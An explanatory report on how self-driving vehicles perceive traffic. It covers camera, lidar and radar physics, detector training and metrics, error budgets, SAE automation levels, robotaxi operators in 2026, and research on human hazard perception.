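# Robust scene understanding for vehicles in traffic: what it requires, how perception systems fail, and what extra sensors add

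## How a vehicle perceives traffic

A self-driving vehicle must work out, many times a second, what surrounds it, how each thing is moving and what the situation demands. Its perception system consists of the sensors and software that turn raw measurements into this account. Such systems already operate on a large scale without a human driver. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was operating in 15 American cities in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). But these systems still fail in unusual road conditions. According to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), floodwater washed a Waymo off a San Antonio road in May, and others reportedly drove into construction areas on California freeways.

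### One crossing, step by step

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second, about 22 miles an hour, toward a pedestrian crossing 25 metres ahead. A delivery van has stopped at the kerb just before the crossing and hides the right half of the crossing. A shoulder and a leg appear past the van's front corner.

Three kinds of sensor can register that person. Cameras record colour and texture, which a vehicle needs to read signals and signs. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses it sends out to produce a cloud of points with accurate distances. Radar works similarly with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026), on the sensors of Amazon's robotaxi company, reports that radar can track moving objects in rain and fog.

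Perception starts with a detector, which takes the measurements from one instant and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a class such as "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1. A van might get a score of 0.97 and a half-visible person 0.55.

The next list arrives a tenth of a second later, and tracking software has to link the two so that it recognises the pedestrian in the new list as the same one as before. From a few linked boxes, the software calculates that the person is 1.5 metres from the car's path and walking toward it at 1 metre per second. It can also keep track of an object that is no longer in view. In an example from Waymo (2021), a car overtakes a slow truck on a freeway and disappears behind it, and the software still allows for that car before it attempts to merge.

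The car predicts a few possible movements for each object it tracks and gives each movement a probability. For example, the pedestrian might have an 80% chance of walking on and a 20% chance of stopping at the van's edge to look. A map helps because people behave differently at a crossing than in the middle of a block. Zoox's software combines live data with a detailed street map that the company prepared beforehand, according to The Robot Report. To use a map, the car must find its place on it, but tall buildings block satellite signals. Software usually corrects the satellite position with gyroscopes, accelerometers and the map itself (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023, *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception*).

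Pandharipande and colleagues divide the next step, planning, into three parts: a route to the destination, a behaviour for the moment (here, yielding) and a local path that the car can physically follow without hitting anything. A controller then converts that path into steering and braking.

The early stages matter because a delay there leaves less distance for braking. At its present speed the car reaches the crossing in 2.5 seconds. The pedestrian enters its path after 1.5 seconds and, if the path is 2 metres wide, leaves it after 3.5. If computing and the brakes' response together take half a second, 20 metres remain. Stopping within that distance requires a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared (the speed squared, divided by twice the distance), which is firm but ordinary braking. If the detector's first box comes one second later, only 10 metres remain and the car must brake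 at 5 metres per second squared, which throws passengers against their belts.

A planner can also allow for people the car's sensors have not detected. Waymo gives the example of a blind curve on a narrow country road, where the car slows because its sensors cannot detect what is beyond the curve. The car should be just as cautious when a van blocks its view of a crossing.

### Training a detector and setting its threshold

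Most modern detectors are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, annotators draw a box around every car, cyclist and pedestrian in recorded images and lidar sweeps. The network produces its own boxes for the same recordings, and a formula called the loss measures how far these are from the annotators' boxes. An optimisation procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many such steps, engineers freeze the weights and test the network on recordings they had held back. The trained network has learned whatever regularities separated the classes in the labelled data, so it gives a high score to someone who looks much like the pedestrians in those recordings, but may not give one to someone carrying a door across the road.

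This procedure doesn't guarantee that a box with a score of 0.55 has a 55% chance of containing a real pedestrian. The actual share of such boxes that contain one might be 40% or 70%, so engineers have to measure it on fresh data and adjust for any difference.

The rest of the software acts only on boxes whose score clears a confidence threshold. The shoulder and leg beside the van count as a pedestrian at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6, where the car keeps its speed until more of the body shows. A lower threshold therefore means fewer misses and more false alarms. A miss can kill the pedestrian, while a false alarm makes the car brake for a shadow or a poster, which risks a collision from behind. Designers can remove many false alarms by requiring a box to appear in two or three successive lists before the car brakes hard, but this delays hard braking by a few tenths of a second, which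 can also be dangerous, as the crossing example shows.

Precision and recall describe a detector's position in this trade-off. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose a test recording contains ten pedestrians and the detector produces 12 boxes, ranked by score. Boxes 1 to 5, 7, 9 and 12 fall on real pedestrians, while boxes 6, 8, 10 and 11 fall on poles and reflections. Two pedestrians get no box.

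| Threshold | Boxes kept | Right | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | top 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| Middle | top 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 78% | 70% |
| Low | all 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 80% |

Average precision summarizes the whole ranking in one number, so comparing two detectors doesn't require picking a threshold. It is the sum of the precision values at each correct box in the list, divided by the number of real pedestrians. Here that gives (5 × 1 + 6/7 + 7/9 + 8/12) / 10, or about 0.73. The two pedestrians without a box add nothing to the sum but still count among the ten. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of average precision over all classes. If the same detector reaches 0.85 for cars and 0.64 for cyclists, its mAP is 0.74. Benchmarks differ in how they calculate these scores, mainly in how closely a box must fit the real object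 to count as correct.

mAP is a handy way to rank detectors and a weak guide to safety. A parked car 80 metres away weighs as much in it as a parked car 10 metres ahead, and a pedestrian whom the detector misses for a tenth of a second costs as much per frame as one it misses until the impact.

### Joining the sensors from above

Cameras and lidar produce data in different formats. A camera pixel gives a direction but no distance, while a lidar point includes distance but no colour. A common solution is to convert both to a bird's-eye view, a grid that represents the ground around the car from above. A grid 100 metres on a side with half-metre cells has 40,000 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that the network calculates from the sensor data for that location.

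Lidar features are easy to place on the grid because every point has coordinates. To place camera features, the network must first estimate distance. In one widely used method, it divides the image into small patches and calculates a probability for each of several dozen distances for every patch. It then spreads the patch's features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. If 25 metres gets 70% and 27 metres gets 30%, the cell at 25 metres receives the features multiplied by 0.7 and the cell at 27 metres receives them multiplied by 0.3. The software then joins each cell's list of camera features to its list of lidar features, and a detector runs on the combined grid.

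On such a grid, a van takes up the same number of cells at 10 metres as at 60, the images from neighbouring cameras join without a seam, and the planner gets the road-surface positions it needs. The weak point is the distance estimate. If it is wrong, the system places a pedestrian's colour and shape in a cell where the lidar has measured bare road. Flattening also removes height, so a sign hanging over the road and a barrier standing on it can look the same unless the features preserve the difference. The cells behind the van are empty because no laser pulse reached them, and a system that treats them as free road makes an error that changing a threshold cannot fix.

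### Stages or a single network

The system that handled the crossing works in stages, each passing the next a result that a person can read, so engineers can trace a mistake. Understanding Robots describes a Zoox ride in San Francisco in which the vehicle reached a portable road sign blocking its lane, reversed for about 100 feet and then changed lanes. An experienced driver would presumably have changed lanes before reaching the sign. A passenger can't tell whether the detector reported the sign late or the planner had the report in time and chose badly. Engineers can find out from the logs if perception, prediction and planning are separate stages.

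An end-to-end model replaces the chain of separate stages with one trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path. Engineers train it largely on recordings of people driving, and the loss measures the gap between the network's path and the human driver's. In early 2024, Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software described a single network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. A staged system passes on only the information its designers thought to include, and a bounding box doesn't record a pedestrian's glance toward the car or another driver's wave. An end-to-end network can use such cues if they helped it predict the human drivers' actions during training.

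When a network's only output is a path, it is harder to find out why the car did something. If the car fails to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing, there may be no box to check, so engineers can't tell whether the network missed the pedestrian or detected them and kept going. They also can't measure the network's recall for pedestrians. Many developers add side outputs, such as boxes or a map of occupied space, which the network calculates from the same internal values. These help, but a side output can show the pedestrian even when the part that produces the path doesn't use that information. To fix a fault, engineers add examples and retrain the whole network, then have to check that its driving hasn't got worse in other situations. Many designs fall between this approach and a fully modular one, with stages that engineers train together but whose outputs they can still read.

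### Who is responsible for watching the road

The industry classifies automated driving by J3016, a standard set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It has six levels: no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). At Levels 0 to 2 the driver remains in charge, according to Choi's *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. From Level 3 upward the system performs the complete driving task, though at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself, but only within its operating domain, the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its maker designed it. Level 5 has no such limits. The main purpose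 of the 2021 revision was to clarify the line between Levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

The automation level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels. It describes who has which role, not how well they perform it. A driver who ignores the road while a Level 1 feature is on is still the driver under the standard, and a Level 4 system may have a worse detector than a Level 2 system. At Level 2, an attentive human may notice an object the detector misses, but a driverless car has no one to do this.

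### The main operators in late 2026

The sensor information in the table below comes from the companies' own documents. The counts for Waymo's newest system come from Waymo (2024), Tesla's information from its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), and Zoox's from *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025). For Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, the table uses the figures Baidu gave when it unveiled its RT6 vehicle in 2022.

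| Operator | Vehicle | Sensors for the outside world | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Ojai van, sixth-generation system | 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars, microphones | 15 US cities |
| Tesla | Model Y Robotaxi, Cybercab | cameras, microphones | Texas and Florida |
| Zoox | purpose-built, no steering wheel | cameras, lidars, radars | San Francisco and Las Vegas |
| Baidu Apollo Go | RT6 | 12 cameras, 8 lidars, radar and ultrasonic sensors | several Chinese cities |

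Waymo's fleet is by far the largest of the three American ones, with around 4,000 vehicles according to Understanding Robots, compared with about 100 for Zoox. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that the Ojai is Waymo's first vehicle with the new sensors, while the older Jaguars carry 29 cameras and five lidars. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then paused freeway driving everywhere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Zoox's sensors also include a longwave infrared camera, which registers heat, according to The Robot Report.

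Tesla stands apart in the table because its cars, according to Fortune (2025), rely solely on video cameras. The same article quotes a Waymo vice president, Srikanth Thirumalai, who calls lidar and radar "an additional safety net". Tesla has systems at both Level 2 and Level 4 of J3016. Its interaction plan describes the Model Y Robotaxi's system as Level 4, and Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) puts the two-seat Cybercab, which typically has no steering wheel or pedals, at the same level. The version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to car owners as "Supervised" is Level 2. Texas Public Radio reports that the number of Tesla autonomous vehicles on the Texas register rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November. In California, though, Tesla's robotaxis have safety drivers behind the wheel.

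The operating domain that Tesla claims for its robotaxis covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking garages, by day and night, in light and moderate rain, fog and snow. It excludes flooding, heavy rain and snowy or icy roads. A car that meets these conditions unexpectedly is supposed to pull over at the nearest safe place and park, which requires it to recognise them first.

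## What robust scene understanding requires

A perception system must let a vehicle do more than pull over before floodwater or thick fog, and a builder needs the full list of requirements before choosing sensors or training a network. The usual target is the reliability of a human driver, but that phrase has two meanings, and a system can meet the target in one sense while falling well short in the other.

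### Two senses of human-like reliability

The rate of crashes per mile covers all driving, most of which is routine. Competence in unusual scenes is the share of rare situations that a driver handles properly, whether or not mistakes lead to a crash. Waymo's driverless cars now crash less often per mile than human drivers on the surface streets where they operate, but they have repeatedly failed in situations that ordinary drivers manage.

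Both can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose human drivers and a driverless fleet each cover 100 million miles and meet an unusual scene, such as a burst water main or a sofa in the lane, once every 1,000 miles.

| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in ordinary traffic | 190 | 40 |
| Crashes in unusual scenes | 10 | 30 |
| All crashes | 200 | 70 |
| Unusual scenes handled wrongly, out of 100,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

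The fleet has 65% fewer crashes than human drivers, mainly because it avoids crashes caused by drinking, texting or falling asleep at the wheel. But in unusual scenes it crashes three times as often as human drivers do, and it mishandles five times as many of those scenes. Most of these mistakes only block a lane or delay a passenger, so they barely affect the crash count.

The fleet's lead over human drivers also depends on the mix of scenes. In a city with 7.5 times as many unusual scenes, the fleet would have 40 crashes in ordinary scenes and 225 in unusual ones, while human drivers would have 190 and 75. Both total 265, so the fleet would lose its lead even with the same software.

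### Six requirements

A crash rate becomes clear only after many millions of miles, so a builder also needs requirements that engineers can test beforehand.

1. Notice any solid obstacle, named or not. A detector trained on labelled classes has no box for a sofa that fell off a truck, but the car still has to stop. Engineers can place objects from outside the training classes on a closed track and record how far away the system first reports the space as filled. With half a second of delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 25 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 100 metres from 65 mph. The same software must then drive in ordinary traffic, because a car that brakes for every plastic bag would pass the track test too.

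2. Place it in space. A ladder sticks out two metres behind a pickup. If the system's box ends at the tailgate, the car behind has two metres less room than it calculates. The test is to compare reported positions with surveyed ones and to look at the largest errors separately. A system with an average error of 20 centimetres can still be five metres off for one object in a thousand.

3. Remember what has gone out of sight. A child on a scooter rides behind a parked van at 3 metres per second. Two seconds later the child may be anywhere within about 6 metres of the point where they disappeared, and the car should treat that whole area as possibly occupied. Engineers can delete an object from a recording for one, two or four seconds and check that it reappears inside the area the software had kept for it.

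4. Read the relations between things. A bicycle on a rack is not a cyclist, although it moves at traffic speed and looks just like the bicycles in the training data. To test this, engineers can use pairs of scenes that differ only in the relation, with the same bicycle first on the rack and then under a rider, and compare the predicted movements.

5. Infer rules and intentions. When a parked car's indicator starts to flash, its driver will probably pull out. When cars stay put at a green light, an officer hidden from view may be holding them. Engineers can stop thousands of recordings just before something happens, collect the software's probabilities for what comes next and compare them with the actual frequencies, as they do with a detector's scores.

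6. Recognise when the information is too poor, and slow down. With the same delay and braking as above, a car that can see 20 metres of road can travel at about 27 mph and still stop in time. If fog cuts the view to 10 metres, the limit is about 17 mph. Engineers can add fog or glare to recordings, or cover a sensor, and check that the car slows before its misses increase. They also have to count needless slowdowns, since a car that crawls everywhere would pass.

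In December 2023, a Waymo car misread the relation between a tow truck and the pickup it was pulling, and hit the pickup. A few minutes later, another Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo (2024) traced both collisions to a persistent mismatch between the directions the two trucks pointed, which led the software to predict the pickup's movement wrongly. A perfect detector could have put accurate boxes on both trucks without preventing the collisions. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so they can all share a blind spot in a way that two human drivers rarely do. Nobody was hurt, and the company began to roll out a fix on December 20.

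### How well people anticipate hazards

Psychologists study several of these abilities in people as hazard perception, which means anticipating dangerous situations on the road ahead. Learner drivers in Britain must pass a test of it. According to the government's guide, *Hazard perception test*, they watch 14 video clips of everyday roads and score points by spotting each "developing hazard" as soon as it begins. A developing hazard is something that would make a driver change speed or direction, so a parked car doesn't count until there is a sign that it will move. The clips contain 15 such hazards, and a learner needs 44 of 75 points to pass, according to *Hazard perception clips get a modern makeover*.

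Scores on hazard perception tests have some connection with crashes. *Hazard Perception in Driving*, a research review, reports an estimate that the British test cut new drivers' crashes on public roads, excluding low-speed ones, by 11.3% in the following year. Horswill, Hill and Wetton found in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* that new drivers in Queensland, Australia, who failed a similar test were 25% more likely to crash within a year. The researchers controlled for age, sex and amount of driving, but the confidence interval is wide, from 6% to 48%.

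An ordinary driving exam predicts crash risk poorly. The US National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) cites figures that 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts and nearly a third of new drivers crash in their first year. It also describes a randomised trial of 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State, in which training raised hazard-perception scores from 40% to 63%. The learners had kept the skill 65 days later.

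Whether such training prevents crashes is less clear. *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016) followed 5,251 Californians aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their road test. The licensing offices alternated weekly between giving participants a brief computer course on hidden hazards and giving them only the course's opening test. Those who took the course found about two of nine hazards before it and nearly seven after it. Over the next 12 months, trained young men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained young men. Trained young women had 10.7% more than untrained young women, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual scores were unrelated to crashes. A good score on a hazard test is therefore weak evidence of a low crash rate, in people and presumably in machines.

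Much of the benefit of driving experience seems to come after the driver has seen the hazard. Many studies found that novices spot hazards about as quickly as experienced drivers, according to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, but others found that novices take longer to respond once they have seen them. *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers* tested drivers in a brain scanner and reports total reaction times of 3.58 seconds for novices and 1.32 seconds for experienced drivers. At 30 mph, a car travels about 30 metres in the extra 2.26 seconds. A machine has the same weakness if its detector finds a parked car in time but its prediction stage fails to predict that the car will pull out.

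Experienced drivers also look in different places than novices do. Novices scan the road less widely from side to side, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experienced Drivers Keep Their Eyes on the Road Differently*. *Self-explaining roads* describes an experiment in which everyone looked at the conspicuous objects in films of traffic, but only experienced drivers looked at inconspicuous things that mattered for driving.

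*The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age* (Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues, 2003) tested whether drivers look at places where a hazard might be hidden. The researchers put 72 people in a real car surrounded by screens and tracked their eyes through 16 risky scenarios. The group included 24 novices aged 16 or 17, 24 experienced drivers aged 19 to 29 and 24 experienced drivers aged 60 to 75. In one scenario, a truck just before a crosswalk hid part of it, much like the van in the crossing example. Only 9.5% of the novices looked past the truck's front edge for pedestrians, compared with 28.6% of the younger experienced drivers and 57.1% of the older ones. No pedestrian ever stepped out, because the researchers didn't want to make the drivers unusually watchful.

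In the six scenarios that Pradhan and colleagues report in detail, the three groups recognised the risk 26%, 40% and 70% of the time. A car that slows at every blocked crosswalk would therefore do better than most people. But the older drivers' fatality rate was almost identical to that of drivers aged 20 to 25. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that declining eyesight and slower reactions cancel out the benefit of anticipating better. Older people are also more likely to die from a given injury. Under either explanation, human drivers too can be more reliable in one sense without being more reliable in the other.

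Engineers have begun to give machines similar tests. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes a hazard alarm built on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The alarm's score is the time it overlaps with the real hazard, divided by the total time covered by either. If a hazard lasts from second 4 to second 8 and the alarm from second 5 to second 9, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The researchers added ordinary driving until there were roughly 34,000 frames each with and without hazards, so an alarm that never stops scores badly. Hazards are much rarer in real traffic, so an alarm with a decent score could still give frequent false alarms on a normal commute.

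The equivalent of eye tracking for a model is having it point to the danger. *INSIGHT* (2025) describes a model trained to do this on images in which people had marked the centre of the area that most needs attention. The researchers held back only 100 of their 1,000 images for validation, and a point in a still image can't show whether the model would have found the hazard in time. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns* describes a video test for taxi drivers with a stricter rule. Each hazard has a time window that opens when the hazard starts to emerge and closes when braking or swerving could no longer prevent a collision.

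### How people fail

Drivers who pull out in front of a motorcycle often say they looked and saw nothing. Researchers call this a "looked but failed to see" error. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue in *Normal blindness* that it is a by-product of mental processes that usually work well, and that the same processes make people overlook typos.

Memory may be part of the problem. *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* (Robbins, Allen and colleagues, 2019) describes three experiments in a simulator with a full-size car. In two, the researchers stopped the simulation just as the driver began to pull out at a junction and asked what was coming. Across all three, drivers failed to mention an approaching motorcycle 13% to 18% of the time.

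In the last experiment, 45 drivers wore eye-tracking glasses, and 16 of them failed to report a motorcycle. Eleven of them had looked straight at it, for about as long as drivers looked at motorcycles they did report. But 2.2 seconds had passed since their last glance, compared with 1.0 second when drivers remembered the motorcycle, and they had turned their heads more in between. Eleven cases is a small sample, and a driver who can't name a vehicle a moment later may still have taken it into account. But if forgetting causes some of these crashes, software has an advantage, because it can keep a motorcycle in its list of tracked objects while other sensors cover the opposite side of the junction.

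Fatigue and alcohol affect drivers who would otherwise manage well. *Hazard Perception in Driving* links fatigue, alcohol and distraction to performance on hazard tests. A driver who nods off for two seconds at 30 mph travels 27 metres with closed eyes. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers killed 11,904 of the 39,254 people who died on American roads in 2024. Speeding played a part in 11,288 deaths, and some crashes involved both alcohol and speeding.

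All of this raises the average human crash rate without making a sober, rested driver any less capable. A machine can therefore crash less often than the human average just by staying alert, and still be worse than a sober, rested driver at understanding an unfamiliar scene.

### An error budget

To match human drivers on deaths, a perception system must limit how often it fails, and that limit depends on the current death rate. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, gives an estimated 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. The newest rate, from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second (1.05 against 1.15 in 2025), so the full-year rate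 is a better basis for the limit.

This average covers very different kinds of driving. In 2025 the rate ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Leaving out deaths in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver would lower the 2024 rate from 1.19 to about 0.83, assuming such drivers account for a small share of the miles. A builder who wants to match sober drivers has to aim for a rate closer to 0.83.

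At 30 mph, driving 100 million miles takes 3.3 million hours, or 12 billion seconds. A system that processes ten frames a second processes 120 billion frames in that time. At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about one death per 110 billion frames.

No detector comes close to making only one mistake in 110 billion frames, and none has to, because most mistakes do no harm. For example, a detector may misplace the box around a car parked across the street, or miss a pedestrian for a single frame while the tracker keeps following them. The dangerous mistakes are the ones that last. A half-hidden person in poor light looks almost the same a tenth of a second later, so a detector that has just missed them will probably miss them again.

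As another invented example, suppose that the limit is one death per 100 million miles, and that once every 100 miles someone crosses the car's path so closely that it has to brake. That makes a million encounters in 100 million miles. Suppose also that missing the person for the whole first second, or ten frames, leads to a collision half the time, and that one in ten of those collisions is fatal. The system can then miss that whole second in at most 20 of the million encounters, or one in 50,000, because 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 death.

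The chance of ten misses in a row is q × r^9, where q is the chance of missing the person in any one frame and r is the chance that a miss repeats in the next frame. Setting this equal to 1/50,000 gives the largest share of frames in which the detector may miss the person:

| Chance that a miss repeats in the next frame (r) | Share of frames the detector may miss (q) |
|---|---|
| same as for any other frame (r = q) | 34% |
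| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.005% |
| 100% | 0.002% |

The permitted error rate varies by a factor of about 17,000, although the number of deaths, the speed and the frame rate are the same in every row. Engineers therefore have to count misses per encounter and measure how long each miss lasts. They also can't let perception errors account for all the permitted deaths, since planning mistakes, faulty brakes and other drivers' errors kill people too.

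The same calculation can be applied to rare scenes. If one kind of scene comes up once in a million miles, the fleet meets it 100 times in 100 million miles. With the same chances of collision and death, the fleet could miss the obstacle in 20 of those 100 scenes and cause one death. That one-in-five failure rate would be hard to detect from the fleet's death rate, but a hundred kinds of scene handled that badly would cause 100 times as many deaths as the budget allows.

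## What cameras, lidar and radar each measure and miss

No detector can meet an error budget for detecting people if those people do not appear in the sensor data. A builder therefore needs to know when each sensor stops working, as well as how accurate it is on a clear day.

Pandharipande and colleagues divide sensors into passive ones, which measure energy already present in the surroundings, and active ones, which emit energy and measure the response. Cameras are passive, so they depend on the available light. Lidar and radar are active, so they work in the dark, but safety rules cap their output and other vehicles' signals can interfere with them.

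### Cameras

A camera's lens projects light onto a chip with millions of pixels, and each pixel measures how much arrives during the exposure. An object of height H at distance Z is f × H / Z pixels tall in the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 2,000, a 1.7-metre adult 100 metres away is 34 pixels tall, which is usually enough to recognise a person.

A network picks out objects by differences in brightness and colour, so a dark coat against wet asphalt can be hard to find even in daylight. Very large differences in brightness also cause problems, because a single exposure with 12-bit pixels covers a ratio of about 4,000 to 1, and a sunlit road can be 10,000 times brighter than a car just inside a tunnel. Cameras built for cars combine several exposures to reach about a million to 1, but anything that moves between exposures may smear. When a low sun shines into the lens,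 its light scatters inside and washes out parts of the image.

A lamplit street gets roughly a thousandth of the light of an overcast day. The camera can amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise, or expose for longer, which causes blur. During a 30-millisecond exposure, a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 30 centimetres, enough to smear a person standing 5 metres away across about 120 pixels in a side camera with the same focal length.

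Water on the lens blurs and defocuses the image, according to the survey *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025). A drop that a driver could look past on the windscreen may spoil much of the picture when it sits on a lens the size of a fingertip. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) sorted the 58 recordings in K-Radar, a dataset with a lot of bad weather, by the state of the camera image. Snow, rain or fog hid part of the image in 28 recordings and all of it in nine, while the other 21 were clean.

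### Lidar

A lidar calculates distance by multiplying half of a pulse's round-trip time by the speed of light. The round trip takes 333 nanoseconds for a surface 50 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres, and commercial units reduce the error to a few centimetres by fitting the shape of the returning pulse. This error barely grows with distance.

The gaps between lidar points grow with distance. The AT128, a widely used lidar from the Chinese maker Hesai, sends its pulses 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees apart vertically. At 100 metres, the points are 17 centimetres apart horizontally and 35 centimetres apart vertically, so about 14 of them land on an adult. At 200 metres, only three or four do. Older units are much coarser. The 32-beam lidar used for nuScenes, a public driving dataset that many researchers use as a benchmark, has beams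 about 1.3 degrees apart. At 100 metres that leaves a gap of 2.3 metres, large enough for a whole person to fit between two beams.

A lidar's range also depends on the surface, because the light that returns is proportional to the surface's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance. If a lidar can just detect a surface that reflects 80% of the light at 280 metres, it can detect one that reflects 10%, such as a black coat, only up to about 100 metres. A puddle or a polished car door can reflect the pulse away from the sensor and leave a hole in the point cloud. The reflective coating of a road sign may return so much light that false points appear around the sign.

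Some newer lidars emit a continuous beam of changing frequency, which lets them measure an object's speed directly. The measured speed helps detection, but it doesn't make up for weaker measurements in other respects. *4DLidarOpen* (2026) tests one detector on three lidars, and the speed-measuring unit came last with an mAP of 63.6, against 69.6 for the AT128. In a separate test with much lower scores overall, adding the measured speed raised mAP from 21.6 to 28.8.

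Cost used to be the main argument against lidar. In the mid-2010s, a 64-beam unit from the American company Velodyne cost about $75,000. In late 2024, Hesai announced that its ATX model for passenger cars would sell for less than $200. At that price, eight units, the number on Baidu's RT6, would cost less than $1,600. Long-range units for robotaxis cost more, and every lidar also needs mounting, cleaning and computing power. In *Leveraging Previous-Traversal Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection*, Käppeler, Çiçek and colleagues (2026) still call lidar expensive and say this limits how widely it can be used.

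### Radar

Most car radars work at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. An approaching object raises the frequency of the echo by twice its speed divided by the wavelength, or about 5,100 hertz at 10 metres per second. Radar therefore gets speed from a single measurement, while software using a camera or an ordinary lidar has to compare positions over time.

Radar measures only the part of an object's speed that points along the line of sight. In the crossing example, the pedestrian who steps out from behind the van walks across the car's path and hardly toward the car, so the radar measures a closing speed of almost exactly 10 metres per second, as it does for the kerb.

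Radar measures direction poorly. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.039 radians, or 2.2 degrees. At 100 metres, this angle spans almost 4 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. Matching the AT128's 0.1 degrees would take an antenna more than 2 metres wide.

Together, these two limits explain why radar systems can miss stopped cars. A stalled car ahead approaches at the speed of the radar's own vehicle, but so do guard rails, manhole covers and overhead signs, and the radar can't reliably distinguish which of them is in the lane. A car that braked for every such echo would brake constantly, so designers of driver assistance have often made the software ignore stationary echoes. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Multimodal Fusion and Vision-Language Models* (2025),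 a survey, also attributes radar's weaker results on parked vehicles and road signs to its low resolution.

Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, measures height in addition to distance, direction and speed. It combines many antennas, so that 12 transmitters and 16 receivers, for example, can act like 192 receivers. The radar can then distinguish objects about 1 degree apart, or 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, which is enough to separate a bridge from a truck stopped beneath it. This is still ten times coarser than the AT128 lidar's horizontal spacing. Strong echoes from one direction can also leak into others as noise.

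Radar waves pass through plastic. Pandharipande and colleagues note that manufacturers commonly put radars around bumpers and brand emblems, where a camera's view would be blocked.

### How large the distance errors get

One way to infer distance from images is to use two cameras side by side. An object's position differs between the two images by a number of pixels, the disparity d, and its distance is Z = f × b / d, where b is the spacing of the cameras. A small disparity error δd then causes a distance error of about

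Z² × δd / (f × b).

With f = 2,000 pixels, b = 0.3 metres and an error of half a pixel, the depth error is about 2 metres at 50 metres and 8 metres at 100 metres. Doubling the distance quadruples the error because it also halves the disparity, here from 12 pixels to 6. The table adds the camera spacings from K-Radar and from KITTI, an older driving dataset, keeping the focal length and half-pixel error the same.

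| Distance | Cameras 0.12 m apart | 0.3 m apart | 0.54 m apart | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.8 m | 0.3 m | 0.2 m | a few cm |
| 50 m | 5.2 m | 2.1 m | 1.2 m | a few cm |
| 100 m | 20.8 m | 8.3 m | 4.6 m | a few cm |

With one camera, software can estimate an object's distance from its usual size and its height in the image. A child 1.2 metres tall at 30 metres is 2,000 × 1.2 / 30 = 80 pixels tall. If the software mistakes the child for a 1.7-metre adult, it calculates a distance of 2,000 × 1.7 / 80 = 42.5 metres. With the same delay and braking as in the earlier examples, a car at 40 mph needs 41 metres to stop, so it would appear to have just enough room when it is 11 metres short. The estimate shrinks as the car gets closer, so the car can still brake harder, but by then it has used up much of its margin.

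The position of the child's feet in the image provides a check on the distance. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the feet of someone 30 metres away appear 100 pixels below the horizon, while those of someone 42.5 metres away appear only 71 pixels below it. But this check depends on the camera's tilt. If the car's nose tilts by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the image shifts by 17 pixels, which can change an estimate of 30 metres to 36. The check is also impossible if a parked car hides the feet.

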